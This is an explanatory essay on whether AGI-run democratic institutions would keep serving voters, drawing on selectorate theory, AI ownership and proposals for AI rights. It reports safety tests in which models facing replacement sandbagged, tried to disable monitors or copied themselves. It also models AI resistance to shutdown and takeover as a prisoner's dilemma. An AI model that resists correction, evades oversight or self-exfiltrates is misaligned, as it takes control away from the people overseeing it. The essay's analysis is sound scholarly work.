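# Would democratic institutions still govern and protect people if AGI systems ran them?

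## Background: institutions, democratic control and AGI

Democratic institutions are the elections, parliaments, courts and public agencies through which a people governs itself. People have always done the work inside them, such as assessing claims, hearing cases and making arrests. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that can do nearly all human mental work at least as well as people can, could take over most of that work. The institutions might then carry on much as before, with voters still in charge and perhaps better served. Or elections might still be held on schedule but have little effect on how the country is governed. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about which is more likely, partly because they use the same words for different things.

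### Institutions, control and AGI

The economist Geoffrey Hodgson defined institutions in *What Are Institutions?* (2006) as systems of established social rules that structure how people deal with one another, which includes money and table manners. A narrower sense is more useful for questions of government, where an institution is a lasting set of rules together with the organisation that applies them, such as a court, a tax office or a parliament. *Prospects for institutional research* (Hodgson, 2019) points out that such organisations have rules about who belongs to them and who is sovereign in them. AGI could strain the rule about who is sovereign.

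Hodgson holds that institutions depend on people's shared habits and beliefs, so a law that everybody ignores is no longer a rule in his sense. He also observes that a power can exist while nobody is using it, as the British monarchy does when the royal family is asleep, but that it may lapse if it is used too rarely. Voters' power to dismiss a government is one such power. Hodgson was writing about human beings, and nobody knows whether rules stay in force when software does most of the rule-following.

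Democratic control is the people's practical ability to choose, direct, question and remove those who govern, through votes, legislatures, courts and rights. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, also requires that power be practical. Its measure of democracy includes free and fair elections, universal suffrage and open competition between parties, but elected officials must also hold power in fact. The report defines a liberal democracy as one that also has checks on the executive by the legislature and courts, and a rule of law that protects everyone's civil liberties equally.

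Consultation gives people input, but as Lazar and Pascal (2023) write in *AGI and Democracy*, "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". Whoever invites the input also sets the agenda and decides where input is welcome. Lazar and Pascal had AI companies in mind, but a government ministry can do the same.

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in the level of performance they require. Lazar and Pascal require a system to match the median human in every cognitive function. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, require it to perform at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. The difference matters for government because a system that met the higher standard would outperform most of the people whose job was to check its work.

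Current AI systems are capable enough to make the question practical. Early in 2025, Bullock and colleagues cited a model that solved 49% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software engineering tasks, as a sign of early promise. That figure is now long out of date. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length. Completing long tasks is still some way short of holding public office, and no AI system runs a government, though many agencies already use AI to sort data and support decisions.

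### What it means for AI to run an institution

Bullock and colleagues divide government into politics and administration, a distinction they take from an 1887 essay by Woodrow Wilson. Politics determines who decides, who makes the rules and how a country selects those people, while administration covers the choices and actions that follow. They also grade government uses of AI by how much discretion they involve, from handling data to supporting decisions to full autonomy. They expect that with AGI, "artificial bureaucrats" able to exercise judgement in complex work will become the default for most governing tasks.

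Autonomy can mean several things, because AI can advise an institution, carry out its decisions, make them, or enforce them. A hypothetical agency that pays a monthly disability allowance can illustrate these roles. Parliament has set who qualifies and how much they receive, a minister answers for the agency, several thousand caseworkers handle claims, and an independent tribunal hears appeals.

Suppose the agency first uses AI only for advice. The AI reads a claimant's medical file, summarises it and recommends a payment. A caseworker makes the decision and signs it. The claimant can appeal to the tribunal, which can ask the caseworker for her reasons. Caseworkers can reject the AI's recommendations, and a manager can switch it off and accept slower work. But after 99 correct recommendations, the caseworker may no longer be reading the file when the hundredth arrives. Lazar and Pascal, citing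 decades of work on automation, call it a doomed project to automate a task and then rely on people to oversee it at critical moments. "Doomed" may be too strong when a tribunal can reopen the decision without time pressure, but an agency could drift this way from advice to automated decisions without anyone choosing to.

Letting an AI carry out decisions can remove a check on ministers, even if caseworkers still make the decisions. The AI sends the letters, pays the money and updates the records, which clerks used to do. Claimants can appeal as before, and can also complain if the AI pays the wrong sum. Managers can halt the system if they have another way to make payments. But suppose a minister orders the agency to stop payments in a district that voted against him. When clerks did this work, the order had to pass through dozens of people, any of whom could refuse, stall or call a journalist.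 With the AI, the minister may need only a technician.

When the AI decides claims under the statute, no person opens the file unless somebody objects. The minister still answers to parliament for the results. The claimant can appeal, and a human tribunal can look at her case afresh, but a second copy of the same model may well repeat the mistake. The minister or parliament can suspend the system, but the caseworkers will have found other jobs by then, so suspension could mean that nobody gets paid. Bullock and colleagues also note that nobody can punish an AI as they would an official, and that a single model shared by many agencies can make the same harmful decision in all of them.

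If the AI can also enforce its decisions, it finds an overpayment, orders the claimant to return it and takes the money from her bank account without a clerk or bailiff. She can go to court, possibly after the AI has taken the money. The court can order the agency to stop, but the order works only if the AI, or a person who holds the technical controls, complies. The person able to stop the agency in practice may therefore be an official, the minister or an engineer at the company that supplies the model, even if the law gives that power to someone else.

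Machine enforcement can also remove the leniency that laws rely on. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The American road safety regulator had Tesla recall the software in 2022, although police officers can still let a human driver off for the same thing. An agency that never overlooked a late form would likewise treat people more harshly, even if the law stayed the same.

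Parliament still decides what the allowance is for. Lazar and Pascal doubt that delegation would stop there. They define governing as designing, implementing and enforcing rules, and they expect that if an AI performs tasks better than people, people will be tempted to let it choose the tasks, and later to let it set society's priorities. AI would then have moved from administration into politics without a coup or a rogue machine. This is a prediction about human temptation, and no experiment supports it. The imagined agency does show that no single handover has to look like giving up control.

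### Protection without control, and control without protection

Whether institutions would still govern and protect people involves two questions, one about protection and one about democratic control. An institution protects people when it keeps them safe, fed and fairly treated. People control it when they can change what it does or replace those who run it. Protection and control are often present or absent together. In some countries, the disability agency pays on time and voters can remove a minister who mismanages it. People have neither protection nor control under a dictatorship that jails its critics and lets villages go hungry.

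The difficult cases are those with either popular control or protection, but not both. A benevolent government that nobody can remove, such as a kind hereditary ruler or an AI administration that pays everyone well and takes no instructions, protects people who do not control it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economic version in which people stay well off, through owning capital or receiving state payments, but lose their say over what the economy is for. The reverse case is a democracy whose voters can dismiss any minister but leave foreign labourers, who have no vote, unprotected in dangerous lodgings.

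Writers on AGI differ over how much democratic control matters apart from people's welfare. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy as the way to govern the far future. They judge institutions by expected social welfare, which makes control chiefly a means. Lazar and Pascal hold that even an AGI that posed no danger to human survival would not be safe for democracy unless institutions run by people exercised meaningful control over it. A comfortable, well-administered society without that control could therefore meet Goldstein and Salib's standard but not Lazar and Pascal's. Still, control and welfare are linked in practice, because people who cannot remove their government can only rely on its goodwill and have no remedy if that goodwill runs out.

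### How people keep hold of institutions, and lose it

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence. Explicit control is influence that people use on purpose, as when they vote, sue or boycott. Implicit control is influence they have because an institution depends on their work, taxes or obedience. The clerks who might have stalled the minister's order had implicit control, even if they never thought of it that way. Kulveit and colleagues say that this kind is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even brutal regimes ran on human labour, and those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, though sometimes only after many of their victims had died. Kulveit and colleagues worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people would slowly lose both kinds of influence as AI replaced them, without any sudden takeover.

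The two kinds of control are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Kulveit and colleagues count a strike as explicit control, and it is deliberate, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. Votes may work similarly, if a defeated president leaves office partly because soldiers, clerks and taxpayers would not go on serving one who stayed. Or constitutional habit and rivalry among politicians may be enough to make votes count even when the state could manage without the voters. Much of the dispute over AGI and democracy depends on which of these explanations is closer to the truth.

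The other way to lose control is through delegation, in which what economists call a principal gives a task to an agent. For example, a homeowner is the principal when hiring a builder, who wants to finish cheaply, knows what is behind the plaster when the owner does not, and is awkward to dismiss once the roof is off. In a democracy, voters delegate to legislators, legislators to ministers, and ministers to officials, and similar problems can arise at each step.

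AI officials, meaning AI systems that do the work of civil servants, judges, police officers or soldiers, might carry out the decisions of elected politicians more faithfully than human officials do. Bullock and colleagues include among their more speculative hopes that AGI systems could pass the legislature's wishes on to agencies more reliably than human staff do. Much depends on alignment, the extent to which an AI system does what a given person or body wants, and on whose wishes it follows. An AI official perfectly aligned to a minister would carry out the minister's instructions even when voters oppose them. This might make the minister less responsive to voters, because the minister would no longer have to persuade anyone. Bullock and colleagues see this danger too, and expect that if AGI systems are controllable and nobody deliberately builds in ways for many people to steer them,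 control will centralise and very few people will make the decisions.

### How many people have democratic control to lose

Only people who have democratic control can lose it to AI, and they are now a minority. According to Nord and colleagues, whose data run to the end of 2025, 26% of the world's population, or 2.2 billion people, live in democracies and 74% live in autocracies. In 2005, the population was split evenly between the two. Only 7% of people now live in liberal democracies. Our World in Data reports that the number of people living in democracies has fallen from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion.

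These totals rest on expert judgements and depend heavily on how large countries are classified. Nord and colleagues class India, with its 1.4 billion people, as an autocracy; counting it as a democracy would raise the democratic share to somewhat over 40%. For the first time in more than 50 years, they also do not class the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, as a liberal democracy. Their measure of American elections has held steady so far, but their measure of the legislature's constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025 alone. Some of the institutions that would have to deal with AGI are therefore already weakening.

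Goldstein and Salib argue that democratic institutions would last, because leaders who need a majority to stay in office must keep serving it, however much of the work AI does. Another argument for this view is that AI systems with goals of their own would want the law upheld, since it would protect them too. Kulveit and colleagues object that institutions neglect people whose work and taxes they no longer need. Another objection is that whoever commands the AI officials could overrule the voters, because nobody inside the state would be left to refuse.

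## The case that voters would keep AI-run institutions working for them

The argument that leaders must keep serving a majority is part of what Goldstein and Salib call long-term liberalism, the broader view that markets, together with democratic institutions that correct market failures, should govern society even in a future of AGI, explosive economic growth and space settlement. They collect social scientists' standard arguments for markets and democracy, identify the premises of each, and ask whether such a future would make those premises false. They think most would hold. Anyone who expects democracy to stop working therefore has to say which premise fails.

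Goldstein and Salib doubt that an AI planning the economy for everyone's benefit could do better than markets. Much of what a planner needs to know is knowledge that people cannot put into words and reveal only when they choose among real goods at real prices. Even a planner that knew everything could at best equal an ideal market. Economists have proved that a competitive market without failures such as monopoly or pollution reaches a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and that a society can reach any such point by first redistributing wealth. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that no real economy fully meets these conditions. Deciding how to redistribute wealth would also remain a large political task.

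Goldstein and Salib are just as doubtful about handing power to a well-meaning elite. They illustrate their reasoning with invented numbers. In their example, a small group with good morals has a 20% chance of seizing power and building a society worth 50% of the best that is physically possible. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the expected value is 10%, so a democracy certain to achieve 45% would be a far better bet.

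### The comparison with Marx

Karl Marx also wrote at the start of a technological upheaval. Goldstein and Salib credit him with seeing real dangers in industrialisation, including pressure on wages and the concentration of capital and power. He predicted that these trends would lead to a crisis that only the end of capitalism could resolve. Instead, wages rose far above their level in his time, inequality fell and political power spread more widely. Goldstein and Salib argue that Marx overlooked how markets and democracies would respond. Voters got a welfare state, and the American government broke up Standard Oil. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel had given their founders enormous early advantages, but neither company dominates its world market today.

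In the nineteenth century, nobody could have predicted that the work of coal miners would give way to the work of ultrasound technicians. Goldstein and Salib likewise expect that under AGI, markets and elections would keep finding solutions that nobody can describe beforehand. Their argument is a fair warning against forecasts that extend one trend and hold everything else constant. But it is hard to test, because no present difficulty could count as evidence against a solution that nobody can yet describe.

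The comparison also depends on how closely AGI resembles industrialisation, and industrial economies needed people. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews explanations of why elites gave ordinary people the vote, and finds that they often did so to meet their own needs. Rulers wanted mass armies, and most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of major wars. Employers wanted educated workers, which made public schooling attractive to those in power. AI could reduce the need for both soldiers and educated workers. If this history is right, the welfare state grew while governments and employers depended on the people it served, and its success is weaker evidence about what would happen when they no longer do.

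A similar doubt applies to inequality. In March 2026, the economist Phil Trammell argued that Thomas Piketty's thesis of runaway inequality was probably wrong about the past but right about the future. He was speaking on *ForeCast*, the podcast of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He reasoned that full automation would make capital and labour substitutes, so workers would receive a shrinking share of income as capital accumulated.

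The reasons people got the vote may differ from the reasons they keep it. Von Knebel separates the two and cites research in which countries that became democracies later gained about 20% in income per head. That would give even selfish leaders a reason to keep democracy. But those economies ran on human labour, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last without it.

### Which arguments for democracy would weaken

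Goldstein and Salib examine five arguments for democracy and concede that one of them, that voting pools information, may weaken. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is right about a question more often than not, and the voters make their mistakes independently, a majority is right more often than any single voter. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Goldstein and Salib expect future technology to make individual predictions so accurate that pooling them adds little. AGI could also stop voters' mistakes from being independent. If all 101 voters ask the same AI system and follow its answer, the majority is right exactly as often as the AI is.

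The case may be only slightly weaker without this argument, because Condorcet's result applies only to questions with a right answer. Dividing income between the owners of AI and everybody else is mainly a conflict of interests, and elections would still give each side a say.

Goldstein and Salib think two of the other arguments grow stronger. One is that elections let a country correct its mistakes, and the other is that voting, legislatures and rights let groups with different values compromise. A society that included enhanced humans and many kinds of AI would have more to disagree about, and conflict could be more destructive. They are less certain about the argument that elites share power because they fear revolt. The remaining argument, about leaders' incentives, bears most directly on whether governments would keep serving people whose work they did not need.

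### Why leaders serve large coalitions

The argument about incentives comes from selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). As Goldstein and Salib explain it, the theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. Under majority rule it is just over half of the voters, and in a monarchy it might be just over half of the nobles. An autocracy may have a large selectorate, but its leader needs only a few supporters from it.

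Leaders can spend public money on private goods or public goods. Private goods, such as food or cars, benefit only the people who receive them. Public goods, such as roads, education and new technology, benefit everybody, and one person's use of them leaves no less for others. A leader's preference between the two depends on how many supporters the leader has to satisfy.

In a hypothetical country with 100 residents and a government budget of 100, the leader can divide the budget among the supporters in the winning coalition or spend it on a public good worth 3 to every resident. If the leader needs 5 supporters, each can be paid 20. They prefer this to the public good, and the other 95 residents get nothing. If the leader needs 51 supporters, each can be paid just under 2, so they prefer the public good, which also benefits the other 49 residents.

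The leader switches from paying supporters to providing the public good when each supporter's share of the budget would be less than the public good is worth to one person. Here the public good is worth 3 to each person, and the share falls below that once the coalition has more than 33 members. The public good is worth 300 to the country as a whole, three times the budget, so a leader who needs only 5 supporters and pays them directly wastes a great deal. A leader who needs 51 supporters may be no kinder, but provides the public good because it is worth more to each of them than a share of the budget.

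A small coalition also makes high taxes attractive to the leader's supporters. Suppose each of 100 residents pays a tax of 1. If the leader doubles the tax and divides the extra revenue among 5 supporters, each pays 1 more and receives 20 more. In a coalition of 51, each supporter pays 1 more and receives less than 2 more. Small coalitions are also more loyal. A supporter who deserts to a rival may be left out of the coalition once the rival takes office. If the rival chose supporters at random from all 100 residents, the deserter would have a 5% chance of a place in a coalition of 5 and a 51% chance in a coalition of 51. Because members of a small coalition risk more by deserting, the leader can retain their support with smaller payments and keep the rest of the money.

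This arithmetic doesn't depend on who does the country's work. Leaders would still want office after AGI, and majority rule would still require them to win over half the voters, so Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for the incentive to provide public goods to weaken. It could even become stronger. They cite researchers who expect public goods to matter more in the future. If the public good in the example were worth 10 to each resident, a coalition of just 11 would be enough to make the leader provide it.

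Even in a working democracy, the theory predicts protection only for a majority. Everyone else has to rely on rights, courts and the chance of joining the next winning coalition. If the public good in the example were worth only 1.5 to each resident, it would still be worth more in total than it cost, but a coalition of 51 would prefer to divide the money and leave the other 49 with nothing. AGI might produce the same result by making the government richer. With a budget of 1,000 and a public good still worth 3, the 51 could have almost 20 each, though much would depend on whether the extra money could buy better public goods.

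### Income after wages

If AI took over most jobs, most voters would need another income. Goldstein and Salib expect them to vote for one. "Voters do not want to starve", they write, and democracies respond to such pressure with taxes and transfers. Workers in a single declining industry are a minority that other voters can ignore, but job losses from AGI would be widespread enough to create a majority for redistribution. In an interview about the paper, Goldstein and Salib described inequality as a comparatively boring problem whose solution is already known. They favor ordinary taxes and transfers and think special taxes on AI, such as a tax on computing power, are misguided.

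Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxes could prevent starvation, but worry that people would still lose their say over the economy. Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution determines who the customers are. Suppose an economy has a total income of 1,000, of which the owners of AI receive 900 and everybody else receives 100. If people spend what they receive, everybody else makes 10% of purchases. If the government then gives half of the owners' income to the rest of the population, their income rises to 550 and they make 55% of purchases. Companies then have to produce what they want, even if no human works in the factories.

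People would keep this influence as customers only while the transfers continued, and the transfers would continue only while voters could remove a government that tried to cut them. The economic part of the case therefore depends on the political part and cannot replace it if voters lose that power.

Goldstein and Salib also question whether wages would collapse. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either research worth 1,000 or ten school lessons, while a human teacher can give five lessons in a day. The AI is far better than the teacher, but giving those five lessons would take half an hour of computing that could have produced research worth 500. A school would gain by paying the teacher anything less than 500. The more valuable the AI's research becomes, the more the teacher can earn. This argument fails if there is so much computing power that no valuable research goes undone,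 or if AI and people compete for scarce things that people need to live. Goldstein and Salib do not claim to know which of these conditions would hold.

### Who owns the AI

Citizens' influence would also depend on who owned the AI. Goldstein and Salib list four possibilities and expect democracy to work very differently in each, but they describe few of the consequences.

If the government owned a single dominant AGI, it could draw its income from the AGI without taxing anyone. Citizens could no longer put pressure on it by withholding taxes or work, so they could influence it only through their votes. Goldstein and Salib point to Norway, where the state controls a large share of the oil wealth and still responds to its citizens. But they note that Norway needs private companies to help extract the oil, in addition to needing its voters' consent. A government with its own AGI might not need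 private companies.

A handful of companies might instead compete fiercely to sell similar AGIs. The government would need their taxes, but if one company threatened to cut off its services, the government could switch to another. Competition would also lower prices for customers. Citizens who owned no shares would have no economic leverage over the companies or the government, and would rely on the majority's power to tax and regulate.

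Citizens would be strongest if cheap models, almost as good as the best, could do most valuable work and many people owned them. The state would then depend on taxes from a large part of the population. Owners could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers strike today. Goldstein and Salib add that voters could help bring this about through redistribution, which would give ordinary people the money to buy their own AI. A strike by owners would still require many people to act together and to be able in practice to switch off their systems.

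In the last case, billions of AI agents own themselves and sell their labour to buy energy and computing power. People would supply little of the labour or capital that the government taxed. People's position would depend on whether they kept enough votes and whether the AI agents obeyed the laws people voted for.

Goldstein and Salib do not think democracy needs widespread private ownership to work. If one private company owned all the AI labour, almost every voter would stand to gain from taxing it, regulating it or taking it over. They think this would be politically easy and the arrangement stable, although they concede that it would slow growth. The lost growth could be large enough to outweigh what voters gain. Suppose the economy would grow by 30% a year if the company kept its AI and by 15% after a takeover, and ordinary voters would receive a tenth of all income without a takeover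 and half with one. Voters would have higher incomes with the takeover for about 13 years, and lower incomes from then on.

A takeover would also give the government control of the AGI, leaving citizens with only their votes again. Voters could instead leave the company in private ownership and tax it heavily, but then they would have to collect the tax. Von Knebel, drawing on the political scientist Carles Boix, explains that elites accept democracy more readily when they can move their capital abroad, because the threat of leaving limits what voters can take. Elites who cannot leave have more reason to support authoritarian rule. Both possibilities are a problem for Goldstein and Salib. If the company can move its models and profits to another country, voters will struggle to tax it. If it cannot, its owners, who would control the most capable AI in the country, could lose almost everything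 in an election.

Voters can also tax only what their government can reach. If a country bought its AI services from abroad, its voters could not vote themselves a share of the foreign supplier. In the Forethought episode, Trammell discussed why poorer countries might stop catching up with rich ones after full automation, which would leave their voters with less to redistribute.

### Whether leaders would still need the voters

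Selectorate theory takes the size of the winning coalition as given. It predicts how a leader who needs 51 supporters will behave, but it cannot show that the leader will keep needing them. A constitution can require a majority, but somebody has to enforce that requirement when a leader loses an election and refuses to leave office. If AI officials ran the army, the police and the tax office, and obeyed the president, the president in the example might need only the five people who controlled the AI. The theory would then predict rewards for those five and nothing for the other 95. The model therefore supports either side, depending on whom a leader would need after AGI.

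In their interview, Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this danger and discuss how loyal AI bureaucrats and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive by removing the need for a human winning coalition. In the paper, they argue that the right to vote is hard to revoke because taking it away requires either broad consent or a coup. They also see no obvious way for AGI to produce a single all-powerful institution in a liberal democracy. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent that, and rival groups would have little reason to give them up. This argument is convincing against an open proposal to abolish elections. It is less convincing against a leader who holds elections and ignores the results, because separated powers restrain a leader only if the people or machines that carry out orders stay within those limits.

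According to research that von Knebel cites, only about a fifth of democracies that begin to slide towards autocracy avoid breaking down. This is evidence that democratic institutions do not reliably correct themselves. But people staffed those governments, so having human officials did not save most of them.

Goldstein and Salib's argument assumes that AGI arrives in liberal societies. Most people live in autocracies and cannot demand a share of the gains by voting. Even for democracies, Goldstein and Salib warn against complacency and expect that institutions will need updating, "perhaps radically", for example with rules for AI systems that take part in markets or politics. They think many of the rules about AI votes would have to go into constitutions, where an ordinary majority could not change them. Voters can demand such reforms only while the government still has to listen to them,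 so the reforms would need to be in place before AI officials took over enforcing election results.

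## The case that AI systems would uphold the law in their own interest

Voters would be safer if AI systems also wanted the law upheld, and some writers argue that self-interest would lead AIs to want this. AIs with their own goals would compete for energy, chips and land, so they would need property rights and courts to settle disputes without fighting. Robbing people could damage the law that protected the AIs too. The argument doesn't require AIs to care about people. It also differs from proposals to build AI that obeys the law whatever its other goals, because it depends on obedience serving the AIs' own interests.

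### Choosing a country to retire in

An early version of the argument is *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), by the economist Robin Hanson. When Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would want in future, most seemed to prefer weak, short-lived ones without independent values. Experts he met at a workshop mostly accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups should worry more about law.

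Hanson compares choosing robots to choosing a new country. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a place where she could earn a living, buy what she wanted cheaply and not fear for her life or belongings. She would have little reason to consult surveys of the inhabitants' values. While robots are about as capable as people, the two can work and trade together. Once robots are far more capable, people will be more like retirees, who have few skills to sell and live on what they own. They will mainly need neighbours law-abiding enough to leave their savings alone. He expects those savings to buy people a comfortable life in a hugely rich robot economy, though not a central role in it.

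This argument works only if robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves. Hanson also accepts that a large number of newcomers could vote to overturn the law, and that very unhappy ones might revolt.

Younger people expect to grow old, so a law that let anyone rob retirees would threaten them too. This gives retirees a protection that people would lack among robots, because no AI will become human. For Hanson's argument to work, AIs would need another reason to see the robbery of people as a threat to themselves.

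### Why robbing people might endanger AIs

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives such a reason. Without law, the strongest coalition can take what it likes from everyone else. Law prevents this when a very large group commits in advance to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a weak group must then persuade most of the powerful to change sides at the same time. Each attempt to recruit an accomplice risks exposure and punishment, and a bigger plot requires more attempts.

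Success would also leave the robbers less secure, because a majority that had robbed one minority could more easily rob another, which might include some of them. Suppose an AI worth 100 could gain 2 by helping to seize everything people own. If the seizure raised the AI's own risk of losing everything later by 3 percentage points, it would lose 3 on average and do better to leave people alone. This reasoning would apply even to AIs with no sympathy for people. The essay leaves open how much of minorities' safety today comes from law and how much from compassion, which AIs might not share.

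On this account, people could be powerless and still safe, as long as power was spread among many AIs. If three AIs were as powerful as everyone else combined, they could arrange a robbery far more easily than millions of AIs could.

The protection also fails if the robbers can treat their victims as a special case. If every AI understood that the robbery would stop at human beings, the extra risk in the example would fall from 3 percentage points to almost nothing, and the seizure would be worth the risk. A clear boundary between humans and AIs also lets each AI guess which side the others will take, without anyone having to propose a crime. The essay therefore recommends blurring the boundary with a single legal system, a wide range of robots and human-robot hybrids, and plenty of trade and friendship between them. That may be difficult because the difference between a person and a computer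 program is so obvious.

### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AIs

Current law sharpens the boundary by treating every AI as somebody's property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this could push people and AIs into catastrophic conflict. They also wrote *Liberalism Forever*, but here they are concerned more with human survival than with democracy.

In one thought experiment, a company has an AI that only partly shares its goals. An AI that shared more of the company's goals would be worth more, so the company will want to switch the current one off or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from pursuing its own goals, which gives it a reason to resist. Because the police and courts would side with the company, the AI also has a reason to disable them.

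Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, people and AIs, who can each attack the other or leave it alone. People can attack by, for example, shutting AIs down or retraining them, while an attack by AIs means permanently stopping people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order affects the result of this first game.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
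|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Against a peaceful opponent, an attack brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and against an attacker it brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both therefore attack and receive 1,000 each, although both would have received 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, but they choose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

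The evidence cited that AIs would resist comes from safety tests in which models learned that developers planned to replace them. Some models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable the systems that monitored them, or tried to copy themselves to another server. The tests show that models can resist replacement when it conflicts with a goal, but not that AIs would plan a war against everyone who might help their owners.

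Threatening AIs with punishment would add little in this game, because they already expect people to destroy them. A right not to be deleted, similar to laws against cruelty to animals, would work only if the payoffs happened to be favourable. AIs must receive more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. With 5,000 to divide, AIs could have 1,500 and people 3,500. If a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides, and they would fight.

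People and AIs could not solve the problem by signing a peace treaty either. If one side broke the treaty and won, the other would have no court left to sue in.

### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs some of the rights that companies already have, such as the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. At a price of 3, the seller ends up with 3 instead of 1, and the buyer ends up with 3 instead of nothing. But if the buyer can take the goods without paying, a careful seller will refuse to sell. If a court can make the buyer pay, the sale can go ahead.

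An AI might likewise trade a vaccine design for computing time to use as it wished. If the AI had no property rights, its owner could confiscate that time, and if it could not sue, a customer could threaten to destroy it unless it worked for less.

Such deals are small enough for courts to enforce, and the two sides can repeat them. In the combined game, a successful attack yields 5,000 once and ends play, while trade yields 3 for each side every round. After 1,667 rounds, trade has yielded more than the attack would have, and the gains continue. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then have a selfish reason to keep the peace.

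Peace still requires trust, since a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. The more peaceful trade is worth, the less trust each side needs. If trade had a total payoff of 6,000 for each side, a side should choose it only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do the same. If the payoff were 14,000, a 10% chance would be enough. Salib and Goldstein favour granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, so that AIs can see people choosing to cooperate while people could still refuse.

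Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings concern groups of people who could not replace each other with software.

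### When peace pays

The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that gains in the distant future are worth as much as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting, or giving later gains less weight, would generally only require more rounds. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, trade worth 3 a round is worth only 30 in total, however long it lasts. To reach 5,000, that factor must be more than 0.9994. This would take extraordinary patience if rounds were a year apart, but if the two sides traded every day, an AI would only need to value gains a year away at about 80% of gains today.

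In Salib and Goldstein's model, the attacker also receives its payoff only once, but an AI that defeated people would presumably keep using the power stations and factories it had seized. Suppose instead that the AI side gets 3 a round from trade, or 4 a round if it takes everything, with each round again counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. Peace is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and sole possession is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 minus the AI side's losses from the conflict. Peace is better for the AI side only if those losses exceed (4 − 3)/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

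More patient AIs need a stronger deterrent. If each round counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, the AI's loss from conflict must exceed 20 to keep the peace, and at 0.99 it must exceed 100. The AI takes this loss once and gains 1 in every later round, so the more it cares about the future, the more an attack is worth to it. In most repeated games, patience helps cooperation because cheating brings a gain now and losses later, but in this game the attacker's loss comes first.

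The result changes if AIs would be worse off without people. Suppose sole possession were worth only 2 a round because the AIs had lost useful workers. An attack would then leave them 1 worse off in every round, so they would do better to keep the peace even if the fighting itself did them no harm. The more they valued future rounds, the stronger this reason would be. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether human work keeps its value. Salib and Goldstein think it could, for the same reason that a school might keep paying a human teacher while computing power was scarce. But if AIs were short of energy instead of chips, they would have a reason to take the energy that keeps people alive.

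If human work did lose its value, the only reason to keep the peace would be to avoid the losses from war. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both gain from any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 95%, they could expect 76% from fighting and people only 4%. A peaceful division would still be possible, but people's share would be between 4% and 24%.

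The right to trade might speed up this shift, since AIs could spend their earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs duties along with rights. For example, AIs could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight. They also suggest systems that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that AIs would lose more by attacking. But they concede that if an AI could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from them, people would die whether or not it had rights.

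### The city ruled by mice

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether there would be many AIs that need a common law. One AI might get far enough ahead to control the world. Several AIs might merge, or jointly build a successor to pursue a combination of their goals. None of this is certain, but in each case a single dominant AI would have no equals to fear, so the argument from self-interest would fail.

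Even many separate AIs could respect one another's property and still take people's. Nobody assumes that a farmer who takes his hens' eggs also steals from his neighbours. AIs might also inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could verify their honesty. An AI could then show that it would never rob another AI, whatever it did to people. In the earlier example, this would remove the 3-point risk that made robbery a bad choice.

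One reply is that people's property could be so entangled with AIs' property that nobody could take one without endangering the other. For instance, if people and AIs owned shares in the same companies, taking people's shares would mean tampering with the register that also protected the AIs' shares. This would make the theft harder to hide, but a rule cancelling only human-owned shares would be easy to write.

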